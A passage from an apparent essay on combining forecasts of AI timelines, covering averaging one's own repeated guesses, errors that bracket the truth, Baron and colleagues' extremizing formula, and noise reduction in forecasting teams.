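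In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009), Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students at the University of Basel to guess the dates of 40 historical events, and later to guess again. For the second guess, some students assumed that their first was wrong, thought of reasons why, and used those reasons to make a new guess. The others just guessed again. According to The Psychologist, the average of the two guesses was 4.1% more accurate than the first guess for the students who argued against themselves, and 0.3% more accurate for the others. Of the students who argued against themselves, 72% benefited.

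It isn't clear that the arguing helped. Students who just guessed again often repeated their first answer, and averaging two identical answers changes nothing. According to a reanalysis, *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, the difference between the groups disappears on measures of accuracy that don't depend on how often people gave the same answer twice. People may have kept their first answer when they sensed they couldn't improve it.

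The evidence that averaging one's own guesses helps is stronger. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) list several other studies that found a gain. Waiting between guesses increases the gain. Herzog and Hertwig (2014) describe an experiment by Vul and Pashler in which a delay made the errors in the two guesses more independent, presumably because people had forgotten some of what led to the first. A forecaster could estimate a date, estimate it again a month later from different evidence, and average the two. The gain would probably be small, since the second estimate will usually share most of the first one's biases. Unlike people guessing the date of a historical event, AGI forecasters also have no memory of the answer to draw on.

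### Errors on both sides of the truth

Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, explained when averaging two estimates helps. If one estimate is too low and the other too high, they bracket the truth, and part of each error cancels. If both are too high or both too low, the average is exactly as far from the truth as the two estimates are on average. Here are three invented pairs of forecasts for a milestone that arrives in 2030:

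| Ana | Ben | Average of their two errors | Averaged date | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2036 | 5 years | 2031 | 1 year |
| 2029 | 2036 | 3.5 years | 2032.5 | 2.5 years |
| 2034 | 2036 | 5 years | 2035 | 5 years |

Averaging never does worse than picking one of the two at random. It can do worse than picking the better forecaster, as in the second row, where Ana alone would have been off by only a year. When two forecasts bracket the truth, the average beats both only if the larger error is less than three times the smaller. But Ana and Ben don't know in 2026 which of them is the better forecaster. Larrick and Soll found that many people expect an average to be only as accurate as the typical opinion in it, and so try to pick the best adviser instead of averaging.

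A shared bias makes two forecasts less likely to bracket the truth, that is, to fall on opposite sides of it. If each forecaster independently has a 50% chance of being too early, their forecasts will bracket the truth half the time. If each has an 80% chance of being too early, the probability drops to 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. It is probably lower still for two people who have read the same reports.

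Averaging therefore works best between forecasters who are likely to be wrong in different directions. It resembles offsetting, but nobody has to guess how large the errors are, because the forecasters' own errors cancel. For example, in Benjamin Todd's comparison of recent forecasts, superforecasters underestimated AI progress and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The leaders were closer, however, so an equal average might have been less accurate than their forecasts alone.

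### Correcting a group's forecast

Averaging a group's forecasts as probabilities tends to give a result too close to 50%. Jonathan Baron and four colleagues gave two reasons for this in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). One is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the evidence supports 95%, a forecast can be at most 5 points too high but up to 95 points too low, so random errors pull the average toward the middle. Using the median avoids this problem.

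The other reason is that each forecaster knows only part of the evidence. Suppose two people start from even odds, and each then sees a different, independent piece of evidence that justifies a forecast of 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who had seen both pieces would multiply the odds and get 49 to 9, or 84%. But the average and the median of the two forecasts are both 70%.

Baron and colleagues corrected for both effects by replacing the group's probability p with

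pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where a is a number above 1 that the researchers choose by testing it on past forecasts. With a = 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 84%, exactly as in the example. A forecast of 50% stays where it is. If the two people had seen the same evidence, 70% would already have been right, and the correction would have made the group overconfident.

Forecasters should be very careful about applying this formula to AI timelines. It doesn't change the median date, but it narrows the range around it. With a = 2, a 25% chance becomes 10% and a 75% chance becomes 90%, so the range that held the middle 50% of the old forecast becomes the new 80% interval. If Mira's forecast were a panel's average, its 80% interval would shrink from late 2028–2065 to about 2030–2053.

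That would be justified only if the panel's members each knew something different. AI forecasters mostly study the same charts and read each other's work, so their knowledge probably overlaps. The formula also magnifies any bias they share. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 9.3% probability to the MATH score that AI went on to reach, and the formula would have cut that to about 1%.

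Reducing noise is a safer way to improve a group's forecasts. Satopää and colleagues compared training in how to reason about probabilities, working in teams, and picking out the best performers. Less noise accounted for roughly half or more of the gain from each method, and less bias and better information accounted for the rest. Since this was true even of the training, people who forecast AI may score better after a course on common biases but still lean toward early or late dates almost as much as before.
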